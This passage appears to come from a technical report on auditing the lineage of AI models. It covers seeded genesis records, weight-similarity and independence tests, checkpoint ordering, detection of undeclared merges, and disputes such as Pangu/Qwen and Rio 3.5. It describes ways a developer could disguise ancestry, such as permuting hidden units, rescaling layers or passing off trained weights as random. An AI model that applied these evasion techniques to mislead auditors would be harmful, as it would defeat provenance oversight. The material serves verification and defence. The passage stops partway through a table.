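Full re-initialisation ends the search for ancestors, so a dishonest developer has a reason to claim it falsely. The easiest way is to present R50's weights as the initial weights of a new run, in which every later training step could be genuine. A more careful developer would disguise the trained weights to look random, and Choi and colleagues warn that statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out.

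Their remedy is to take the choice of initial weights away from the developer. The training data determines the random seed:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that they can run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns s into the initial weights, and another turns s into the order of the examples. An auditor who has only the hashes of the examples can recompute s, generate the weights and compare their hash with the genesis record.

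The developer can try different values of r, but each gives unrelated weights. The best of all 4.3 billion values would match the signs of only about 32 chosen weights in R50. Changing the dataset slightly gives more seeds to try, but the developer has to double the number of attempts to match each further sign, so nobody could come close to matching a model with billions of weights this way.

The seed shows that the declared initial weights were random, but not that the run used them. The developer could declare random initial weights and then save R50's weights as the first checkpoint. An auditor should always replay the first segment of a run that the developer says started fresh. The replay has to start with the optimizer's running averages at zero.

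The developer needs the data before training starts. If the data arrives in large batches, Choi and colleagues allow a new seed for the order of each batch. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but that matters little for a genesis record, because large language models normally begin with pretraining on text that already exists.

### Comparing weights directly

Most models have no genesis record that anyone outside the company can check. Their weights still hold evidence of where they came from, because two separate random starts are extremely unlikely to resemble each other. The most direct measure is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, a and b:

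cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical lists score 1. Two lists of *n* independent random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is 0.0002 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Training moves the weights of a large model little relative to their size, so a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to 1. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a roughly 4-bit version of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

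Cosine similarity depends on the weights being in the same order. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, and the order of these units is arbitrary. If a developer reorders them and rearranges the weights going into and out of them to match, the model gives the same output, but its cosine similarity to the parent falls to nearly zero. Ordinary compression can also cause such a drop. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that cosine similarity almost vanished in versions of Llama-2-7B after structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a model.

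Another method compares how widely the two models' weights vary. For each layer, the auditor computes the standard deviation of all the weights in one attention matrix, which gives a curve across the depth of the model. The auditor then correlates the two models' curves. Reordering the weights doesn't affect the standard deviation, but rescaling them does. A developer can therefore change the curve without changing the model's output by doubling one attention matrix and halving the one that follows it in only some of the layers.

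Singular values are harder to disguise. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, and neither reordering nor rotating the matrix changes them. Dividing them by their total cancels any rescaling of the whole matrix. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) combines singular values with a comparison of the directions to capture both broad families and the smaller differences that later training leaves.

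These methods work well when nobody is trying to hide a model's ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found that every weight-based method it tested perfectly separated related from unrelated models on unaltered benchmarks. Under the paper's proposed method, true descendants score near 1. Quantised and lightly tuned descendants of GPT-2 models scored at least 0.996. Full fine-tuning and pruning lowered the score, but never below 0.855. Students distilled from a teacher scored about 0.002, as expected for models that share no weights.

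### The independence tests of Zhu and colleagues

A similarity score still needs a threshold. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replace it with a probability. They ask whether two models began from independent random weights, and use the arbitrary order of the hidden units to find out:

1. Compute the similarity between models A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, which leaves its output unchanged, and compute the similarity again.
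3. Repeat this 99 times.
4. See where the original similarity ranks among all 100.

A's original order will rank above every shuffled order if B came from A, but only about once in 100 tries if the models are independent, because the order then has no special relation to B. The resulting p-value is exact for ordinary training methods, whatever data either developer used, and the owner of A doesn't have to trust whoever made B.

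With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version pairs each hidden unit in A with the most similar one in B and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. Zhu and colleagues applied it to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of these models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

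They also checked for false alarms by training two 7-billion-weight models on the same data from different random weights. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values between 0.027 and 0.93, about what would be expected by chance.

Reordering B's hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this test too. Zhu and colleagues designed another for models whose hidden units each have two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", which must be reordered together. The test pairs the units of the two models by their gate outputs, pairs them again by their up outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The result behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of independent models, although nobody has proved that it must.

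This version can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if the models have different shapes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It also worked after partial re-initialisation. The researchers took a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2 and replaced one of its 32 feed-forward blocks with a random block twice as wide, which they trained to imitate the old one. They made 32 such models, each with a different block replaced, and the test linked all of them to Llama 2. They didn't replace all the blocks at once.

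Two runs that start from the same seed do not count as "independent" here, even if neither used the other's trained weights. If the developer honestly started again but reused run P's seed, M could fail the test. A genesis record would clear this up, and the seed recipe of Choi and colleagues would avoid the problem whenever the data or r had changed.

The tests also give the auditor only part of the answer. P1000, S20 and R50 all descend from the same random weights. If M turns out to be related to them, the claim that it started from fresh weights is false, but M could still be either S20 or R50.

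### SeedPrints

A transformer with random weights already favours some tokens over others, and which ones it favours depends on the seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes SeedPrints, a method that uses these preferences as a fingerprint. The tester runs two models on the same inputs, averages each model's outputs and finds the tokens, or internal dimensions, with the highest averages. A statistical test then compares the two models on those tokens or dimensions. The paper reports that the preferences remain detectable throughout training.

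This could let an auditor check a genesis record with little compute. If M was trained from the declared initial weights, it should still share some of their biases. Like the independence tests, SeedPrints can't distinguish two branches that started from the same seed.

### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made the model by converting Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compared how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer in the two models. The correlation averaged 0.927 across the four types of attention matrix, ranging from 0.867 to 0.973.

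The 0.927 is a correlation between two curves, each showing how the spread of a model's weights changes from layer to layer. Any two models whose weights vary more in later layers will score high on this measure, whether or not they are related. For example, if the spread in one model's first four layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in another's it is 1, 2, 4 and 5, the correlation is 0.99 because both curves rise. A cosine similarity of 0.927 between the weights themselves would show that the models are related, because unrelated models score about zero.

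The figure is therefore meaningful only in comparison with those for other pairs. Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models and found that most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Even closely related models rarely exceeded 0.8, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. So 0.927 is unusually high, but not far above the highest Qwen pairs. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, many of them from the same few families, which is too few to estimate how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927 by chance.

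Yoon and colleagues also found similar patterns in the two models' feed-forward weights. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly made from a dense model, they found that the attention curves still resembled the original's. This makes conversion a plausible explanation for Pangu, although one known case isn't enough to estimate how often the method is wrong. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, and they could only guess that Huawei had re-initialised some of the embeddings.

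Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referred to other open-source code. That would explain another piece of evidence described by zhangxinyue (2025), a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code, without implying that Huawei also reused Qwen's weights.

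HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The correlation justified a closer look, but it didn't prove copying. Both models' weights were public, and Zhu and colleagues had published their tests five months earlier, so a neutral researcher could have adapted those tests to Pangu's experts and got a much clearer answer. A genesis record with a dated anchor would have given an even clearer answer.

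### modelDNA and the case of SOLAR

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly in response to this dispute. The tool combines cosine similarity, the spread of the weights, singular values and a comparison of small tensors such as normalisation weights. It samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, which takes about two minutes. A combined score of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and a score between 0.50 and 0.90 is inconclusive. The tool reports each score alongside the background level for unrelated models.

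Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose publishers had documented the parent, and compared each with eight candidates. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the scored test. None of the 107 unrelated pairs counted as a match. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66.

This is a good result from a small test. If the tool wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it would still make no errors on 107 of them about a third of the time. That error rate would matter in practice because each scan compares a model with 37 others. If errors were independent, about 31% of scans of a truly fresh model would wrongly name at least one parent.

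SOLAR-10.7B was in the collection but not in the scored test, because Bin Adil and Aamir knew that modelDNA couldn't handle it. Its 48 layers didn't correspond to Mistral's 32, so modelDNA reported "no match" and noted the difference in layer count. They describe this as an honest abstention. But "no match" is an unfortunate label, since modelDNA has a separate verdict for insufficient evidence, and a hurried auditor could conclude that SOLAR was trained from newly initialised weights.

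Stretching Mistral's curve to 48 layers, as Yoon and colleagues do for models of different depths, wouldn't solve the problem. It would compare SOLAR's layer 24 with Mistral's layer 16, but SOLAR's layer 24 is a copy of Mistral's layer 24, and SOLAR's layer 25 is a copy of Mistral's layer 9. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other would take 1,536 comparisons and would probably reveal the pattern. SOLAR is therefore a hard case for tools that assume layers stay in place, but probably not for weight-based testing in general.

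Deliberate evasion has also defeated several fingerprints that researchers thought were robust, so failing to find a parent is weak evidence that a model has none.

### Cisco's toolkit and its study of Nemotron

Cisco has published a similar tool, the Model Provenance Kit. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a test in which the kit correctly classified 96.4% of 111 model pairs, 55 of which were related. The published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field or distilling a 12-layer model into one with four much narrower layers.

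Cisco counts formal distillation as ancestry, whereas Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher. The correct answer for some pairs of models therefore differs between the two tests, so comparing the tests' accuracy directly would be misleading.

The kit first compares the models' architectures and, if the specifications are identical, classifies the pair as related without comparing their weights. That saves time when sorting downloads, but it is the wrong rule for auditing a re-initialised model. A developer who honestly started again from random weights would probably keep the same architecture, and the kit would then link M to run P, so the auditor should use only the score from the weights.

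Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, did so in a study by Cisco and the company VAIL. They examined Nemotron, a family of models from Nvidia. Nvidia says that it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own. Cisco compared weights, while VAIL compared behaviour by running each model on fixed inputs and summarising how its outputs responded. The researchers then counted how many of each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours were Qwen models:

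| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order, and chance would very rarely produce such a clear ordering. The models built on Nvidia's own weights also behaved more like Qwen than the catalogue average did. Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some training data, which might explain the similarity, but Chang and colleagues say they can't determine this from their study.

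The result holds for groups but is much weaker evidence about a single model. By weights, the Qwen share of a model's neighbours ranged from 7% to 33%, or one to five of only 15, both among the Nemotron models built on Qwen and among those built on Nvidia's own weights. An auditor couldn't tell from this share alone which group a model belonged to. Cisco doesn't accept statistical similarity as proof of ancestry without documents, a check of the checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis. It recommends using a match to decide which models to investigate further.

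### Which checkpoint came first

Suppose the auditor finds that M is closely related to R50. Run R may have started from M, as the developer says, or the developer may have fine-tuned R50 to make M. A similarity score can't tell these cases apart, because it is the same whichever model came first.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family, called a witness, to identify which of two models is the parent. If each model had just two weights, the parent could be at (0, 0), and fine-tuning on different tasks could take one child to (1, 0) and another, the witness, to (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children would be at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them would be 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and the witness would be 45 degrees apart, so the cosine would be 0.71. The model with the lower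 cosine is the parent.

Real models behave much like this, because separate fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Li and colleagues tested 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families. With a single witness, the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of cases. Its accuracy was higher for supervised fine-tuning (96.2%) than for models trained on human preferences, often with reinforcement learning (91.4%). With every available witness, it reached 99.4%. A related method recovered the right order for all five test chains of three successive fine-tuning runs.

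The same geometry should work for M and R50, with P1000 as the witness. If R started from M, then M lies between the other two and will have the lower value. The method is less reliable if the step between the two models is small compared with the distance to the witness, which is likely when reinforcement learning used a low learning rate. Li and colleagues didn't test the method against deliberate tampering with the weights.

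Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to measure how many generations separate two models. They build an artificial third model from the parent's original random weights plus the difference between parent and child:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_parent − θ_child

This model is meant to hold what the child lost or changed. A trained network then combines this model's responses with the child's and measures how well the combination matches the parent. In families of small image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2.

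In the example, S20 is a child of P1000 and R50 is a grandchild, so a score like this might help tell them apart. But the score presumably falls with the amount of change in the weights, not just the number of runs, so one long fine-tuning run could look like two short ones. The method also needs known families to train the network on and the initial weights θ₀, which the auditor would have to get from a trustworthy genesis record.

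### When the weights are secret

A customer who can use M only through an online service can't inspect its weights, but tests that compare only the models' outputs can still find relatives. Li and colleagues ran one such test on their own collection. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, but it doesn't show which model came first.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction from likelihoods, the probabilities that a model gives to chosen texts. Fine-tuning on a task makes that task's training examples more likely, and later models inherit part of the increase. For every pair of models and every task, the method measures how much more likely the examples are under one model than under the other. Between a parent and its child, only one task should have improved.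 Between a grandparent and a grandchild, two should have. Each possible parent therefore gets the score

largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

Suppose the changes for maths, summarising and translation are 0, 0 and 0.5. The score is 0.5, which suggests a parent. If the changes are instead 0.4, 0 and 0.5, the score falls to 0.1. The method then picks the family tree with the highest total.

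Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified the right parent for 74% of models with the actual training examples, but for only 56% with similar ones. Calling every model a child of the root was right 32% of the time. On trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, the method was right for only 23% of models with similar examples, worse than that simple rule.

Reconstructing a family tree from models' outputs requires a list of every task used in the family's training, and these results also relied on knowing which model was the root. A developer hiding a training run would leave its tasks off the list, so the method is better suited to sorting out poor records than to detecting deliberate concealment. When Ogawa and colleagues used the weights instead, a simple distance measure found every parent-child connection in the trees, but not which model was the parent.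 An auditor should therefore ask for the weights before working from outputs.

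## Merged weights

The tests above mostly look for a single parent, but a merged model has several. A merge that the developer declares is the easiest link in the lineage graph to verify, because anyone with the parents' weights can repeat the arithmetic. An undeclared merge can give M the effects of run R even though no declared path includes R.

### Common ways to merge

The simplest merge is a weighted average of checkpoints W₁ to Wₙ:

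M = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + aₙWₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Developers often average the last few checkpoints of one run, which cancels some of the random movement in the final steps. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compares equal weighting with two rules that favour newer checkpoints. A weighted average of two parents, A and B, is a linear interpolation, (1 − t)A + tB. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) uses this to blend a model that reasons at length with one that answers quickly.

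Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line, so the weights keep roughly the same overall size:

M = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω] · A + [sin(tω) / sin ω] · B

Here ω is the angle between A and B, which *SimMerge* (2026) computes separately for each layer. The weights of models fine-tuned from the same base usually point in almost the same direction, so SLERP gives nearly the same result as linear interpolation. At an angle of 4.6 degrees and t = 0.3, SLERP multiplies A by 0.7004 and B by 0.3003, while linear interpolation uses 0.7 and 0.3.

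Task arithmetic starts from a shared base model B and adds a multiple of each fine-tuned model's change from it, known as a task vector:

M = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + … + λₙ(Wₙ − B)

If the λs add up to 1, this is the same as a weighted average, as *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) shows. *DivMerge* (2025) shows that several more elaborate methods also reduce to task arithmetic and differ mainly in how they choose the λs.

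TIES and DARE alter the task vectors before adding them, to reduce interference between models trained for different tasks. TIES keeps only the largest changes, such as the top 20% in *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026). For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to find the dominant sign, then averages only the changes with that sign. For example, changes of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 add up to 0.4, so TIES averages the two positive changes to get 0.3. It then scales this average and adds it to the base, according to the formulas in *MedSAMix* (2025).

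DARE drops each change at random with probability *p* and divides the rest by 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9, a change of 0.02 has a one in ten chance of becoming 0.2 and otherwise becomes 0, so its average is still 0.02.

### Merging in current practice

Merging is now a routine step in making large models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SK Telecom's released base model as a weighted average of its last six pretraining checkpoints, taken only 25 training steps apart. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia also used a merge, over a window of 500 billion tokens, as the base checkpoint for later training. Some developers test averaging and decide against it. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), an average of 13 late checkpoints ranked best overall, but the team kept a single checkpoint because the gains involved trade-offs.

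These averages combine checkpoints from the same run, so they rarely change the answer to an auditor's question. Merges of separate reinforcement learning runs matter much more. Meituan trained separate experts in science and maths, coding, and agentic tasks, then fused them into a 560-billion-parameter model (*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, 2025). *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes forking three reinforcement learning runs from one supervised checkpoint and combining the results with SLERP in two stages.

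The largest *K2-Horizon* model contains both kinds of merge. The team averaged the last four pretraining checkpoints, which were 1,500 steps apart, and continued training from the result. Later it trained five experts with reinforcement learning, including one for search and one for tool use, and merged them. For weights outside the attention and shared-expert matrices, the merge averages a change only over the experts that made it. If only the search expert changed such a weight, the merged model keeps the whole change. The released model therefore got its agentic reinforcement learning only through a merge, and an auditor who traced just one of the merge's parents would miss four of the five runs.

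Merges can also contain other merges. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a model made from 30% of checkpoint E, 30% of F and 40% of G. E was itself half C and half D, so D, which came from reinforcement learning, accounts for 15% of the final model through E alone. *Command A* (2025), on a model from Cohere, points out that a linear merge of linear merges can always be written as a single linear merge. This doesn't hold for SLERP, where the order of the steps affects the result.

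### Checking a declared merge

To check a declared merge, the auditor verifies the parents' hashes, repeats the arithmetic and compares the result with the recorded child. K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, but merging the five experts took a few minutes, so an auditor with the same files could repeat the merge about as quickly.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports a similar check on the merge that produced its 35-billion-weight model. The two parents could store the same tensors in different layouts, so the team first converted them to a common layout and used cosine similarity to confirm that the tensors corresponded. It computed the averages with 32-bit numbers, rounded them to the parents' format and saved the result. It then recomputed a sample of the tensors and required them to match the saved ones exactly. An outside auditor should recompute every tensor, because the extra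 work is small and a dishonest developer could alter just one.

An exact match is possible only if the record settles a few details:

| Detail | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of every parent, including the base | The auditor may start from the wrong files |
| Coefficients, for each layer if they vary | The auditor has to guess the recipe |
| Number format and order of addition | Rounding changes the last digits |
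| DARE's drop rate and random seed | The auditor drops different changes |
| TIES's cut-off and its rule for ties | A few weights get a different sign |
| Tensors copied from only one parent | The auditor may average them or leave them out |

In a nested merge, saving each intermediate checkpoint usually rounds its weights, so the record should list every step even when the steps could be combined into one formula. K2-Horizon's method for attention matrices also decomposes and rebuilds each matrix, and different processors may round the results slightly differently. Unless the developer keeps the software and hardware the same, the auditor will need to allow for small differences in the weights.

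Undocumented steps make even public releases hard to trace. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that the main release of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute AI2, doesn't match the weights from the end of the first training stage or from the end of any of three second-stage runs. Averaging would produce this mismatch, but so would other operations, and a hash can't show which one was used.

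Merging usually leaves no optimizer state. *LLMTailor* (2026) notes that mergekit, a widely used merging tool, handles only the weights and omits the files needed to resume training. An auditor who replays the first training segment after a merge should therefore expect the optimizer's averages to start at zero, unless the record includes a source for them.

### Recovering an undeclared 30% of R

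Suppose the developer mixes some of R50 into S20 and releases the result as M, while still declaring that M is S20. Let S and R stand for the weights of S20 and R50, and suppose each model has only three:

S = (1, 2, 3)  and  R = (1.2, 1.9, 3.4)

M = S + 0.3(R − S) = (1, 2, 3) + 0.3 × (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) = (1.06, 1.97, 3.12)

An auditor with all three models can recover the proportion by least squares, which finds the λ that brings S + λ(R − S) as close as possible to M:

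λ = (M − S)·(R − S) / ‖R − S‖² = (0.012 + 0.003 + 0.048) / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16) = 0.063 / 0.21 = 0.3

The formula gives some value of λ for any M, so the auditor also has to check how well the mixture fits. Here it fits perfectly. If M's middle weight were 2.03 instead of 1.97, λ would be 0.27, but the distance between M and the mixture would be 43% of the distance between M and S. Such a poor fit would be little evidence of a merge.

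Rounding these three weights to BF16 changes the computed λ from 0.3 to 0.3125. The effect is much smaller in a large model because the rounding errors mostly cancel over billions of weights.

A good fit doesn't quite prove that the developer merged the two models, since an early checkpoint of R might also lie between S and R. That is a less likely explanation for a near-perfect fit, because training rarely moves in a straight line. The auditor would reach the same answer in either case, because run R would be part of M's history.

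Even a partial share of R could matter, because merged models can keep abilities gained through reinforcement learning. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning lost less than 10% of their performance under most merging methods, while supervised models lost 18–22% on average. In K2-Horizon's tests, the base model scored 11.0 on an agentic banking benchmark, the relevant expert 24.0 and the merged model 19.5. On a web-search benchmark, the merged model scored 68.1 and the expert 62.5. Neither study tested a simple 30% mixture, so M might retain less of R's abilities.

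### Rio 3.5

In 2026, IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's technology company, released Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion weights. Its model card listed Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as the base and named no other parent. On 14 June, 00INDEX alleged on behalf of the developer Nex-AGI, in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, that Rio was a direct merge of about 60% Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen3.5. Nex-AGI had made Nex-N2-Pro by training Qwen3.5 further for long agentic tasks such as coding with tools.

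Nex-AGI used the same equation as in the example:

Rio − Qwen ≈ α(Nex − Qwen)

AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) gives figures for four parts of the model, and the fitted α was between 0.571 and 0.586 in each. The cosine similarity of the two sides was between 0.984 and 0.993, whereas separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Nex-AGI also removed the built-in instruction that told the model it was Rio and asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none.

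AkitaOnRails didn't repeat the weight analysis, and Nex-AGI had a stake in the result. But the city then confirmed the merge in a corrected model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. It said it had distilled the merged model from a stronger one and had mistakenly uploaded the version from before distillation. *ACLArena* (2026) relies on this documentation to cite Rio as a real example of merging followed by distillation. Nex-AGI's analysis covers only the merged file, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim about distillation.

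Nex-AGI could prove its point so quickly because it had its own weights, and the weights of Qwen and Rio were public. In the example, R's weights may exist only on the developer's disks.

### How modelDNA finds the proportions

Bin Adil and Aamir also use modelDNA's samples to estimate the proportions of a merge. The samples come from the same positions in every model of the same shape, so if M is 70% S and 30% R, each sampled weight of M is 70% of the corresponding weight in S plus 30% of the corresponding weight in R. About 500,000 samples are enough for a model with 7 billion weights.

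With sample vectors x₀ to xₙ for the candidate parents and y for the merged model, the tool looks for proportions α that give

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ

The candidates are nearly identical, with cosine similarities typically above 0.99. Even S and R in the three-weight example have a similarity of 0.997. Quite different proportions can therefore fit almost equally well, and small errors can change which proportions fit best. For instance, suppose errors, chosen to show the problem clearly, change M to (1.06, 1.93, 3.11). An unrestricted fit gives 0.60 of S and 0.39 of R, but requiring the proportions to add up to 1 restores the correct 0.70 and 0.30.

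Under this requirement, α₀ is 1 minus the other proportions, so the equation becomes

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₙ(xₙ − x₀)

Subtracting x₀, ideally the shared base, removes what the models have in common and leaves only the changes from training. These changes usually point in very different directions, so the models' contributions are easy to separate. Averages and linear interpolation always meet the requirement that the proportions sum to 1. Task arithmetic also meets it if the base is one of the candidates, with a proportion of 1 minus the sum of the λs. If the auditor leaves out the base, the fit has to assign the base's share to other models.

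Two candidates can still be hard to separate if one descends from the other or if they learned from similar data. The tool warns when the correlation between their changes is above 0.95.

The tool also measures how much the best single parent's error falls when the other candidates are added to the mixture. The reduction is close to 100% for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge followed by fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with only one parent can still show a reduction of about 25%, because an extra candidate always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore calls a model a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%.

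### Three merges with known histories

Bin Adil and Aamir tested this method on three models with about 7 billion weights each. NeuralPipe is a SLERP merge of two models fine-tuned from Mistral. Its published recipe varies by layer, with one parent's share of the attention weights starting at 0, ending at 1, and rising and falling in between. For attention, the recovered proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones and a largest error of 0.048. For the feed-forward layers, the correlation was 0.970, and the proportions were visibly wrong only in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and any proportion would fit. The mixture removed 78% of the best single parent's error, well above the threshold.

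The result for Monarch was more ambiguous. Monarch combines three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, using a method based on DARE and TIES. The tool recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values, but did not classify Monarch as a merge because the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error. DARE had randomly dropped 40% of the changes and enlarged the rest, which adds noise about 0.8 times as large as the changes themselves. The changes in two of the parents also had a correlation of 0.987. An auditor who checked only the classification would miss the nearly correct proportions.

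The tool's proportions are of little use unless the list of candidates includes the model's true parents. AlphaMonarch, for example, descends from Monarch and isn't a new merge. When the list included Monarch and two unrelated models, the tool correctly attributed AlphaMonarch entirely to Monarch. When the list contained older ancestors but not Monarch, it assigned a proportion of 0.44 to a grandparent. It didn't label the result a merge, but the 0.44 still looked like a proportion in a merge recipe.

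### When R's weights are missing

An auditor without R's weights can calculate only the difference between M and S:

M − S = (0.06, −0.03, 0.12)

This could be 30% of R's change of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), 60% of a change half that size, or the full change from a short fine-tuning run. It shows that M differs from S20, but not whether M contains any of R. Using an older checkpoint such as R20 instead could produce misleading proportions, as with AlphaMonarch.

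A small record of R50, made before its deletion, would solve this. *Training Witnesses* multiplies every model's weights by the same fixed matrix to get its projections, so merging the weights merges the projections in the same proportions. If the developer kept R50's projections, the auditor could recover the 0.3 by comparing them with the projections of S20 and M. Samples from modelDNA would work in the same way. A hash of R50 wouldn't help, because the hash of a mixture has no useful relation to the hashes of its parents.

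Without such a record, the auditor should ask the developer to reproduce M from its declared parents. If M was made by converting S20 with a known method, or by averaging S18, S19 and S20 as declared, repeating that step will produce M exactly. An exact match rules out an undeclared share of R, as long as the script has no hidden inputs and the parents are genuine.

### Further training after a merge

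Training after a merge makes the parents harder to detect because it adds changes that no mixture of them can produce. Suppose further training changes the merged M's weights by (0.1, 0.2, 0), giving (1.16, 2.17, 3.12). This change is at right angles to R − S, so least squares still gives exactly 0.3. But including R now reduces the distance from S by only 15%, compared with 100% before the extra training, so M would no longer count as a merge by modelDNA's threshold.

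In a large model, unrelated training changes are usually nearly at right angles to each other, so the estimated proportion may stay accurate after the fit has become poor. With error measured as distance, the improvement falls below 30% once later training has moved the weights about as far as the merge did. If later training moves the weights in R's direction or away from it, the estimated proportion will change too.

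*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers averaged three pretrained vision models in pairs and fine-tuned five models from each average. Cosine similarity identified both parents of every merged model. But each average gave its two parents equal weight, and the three candidates came from separate pretraining runs. S20 and R50 are much more alike, and R might have far less than half the weight in a merge.

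The K2-Horizon team trained its merged 375-billion-weight model on another 330 billion tokens, so an auditor with only the final weights would have a harder task than in these tests. An auditor who also gets the merged checkpoint from before that training can verify the merge by recomputing it and check the later training separately by replaying segments.

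## What lineage records cannot prove

Suppose every check on M has gone well for the developer. The hashes match, replays of run S produced the recorded checkpoints, and the auditor converted S20 and got M exactly. The developer then argues that M's recorded history contains no agentic reinforcement learning, so M is not an agent. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- The record includes every run that contributed to M.
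- No agentic model shaped M through its training data.
- The recorded settings did what their names suggest.
- Customers who send requests to M get answers from M.
- A model without agentic training can't act as an agent.

Any of these can be false even if every hash and signature in the record is valid.

### What a signature establishes

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records of what AI agents do. They caution that a valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it, not that it is true or includes every relevant fact. Signing also doesn't prevent deletion, so an auditor who can detect edits may still never learn that a statement is missing.

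Genuine evidence can also be about the wrong thing. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, gives the examples of a correct test result for a different version of the software and a signed approval for an earlier file. He proposes a rule for what each source of evidence can establish:

trusted claims = claims made ∩ claims the source is qualified to make

The symbol ∩ means that only claims on both lists count. Someone other than the source must write the second list. For example, a program that runs tests can establish that a test passed, but not that a person approved the release. In the lineage example, a training platform can establish which files went into run S and which came out, because it hashed them. It cannot measure whether M is an agent, so its signature on that claim adds only a promise that the claim is true.

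| Signed claim | What a valid signature adds | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| S20 has this hash | Who recorded the hash | Whether run S produced the file |
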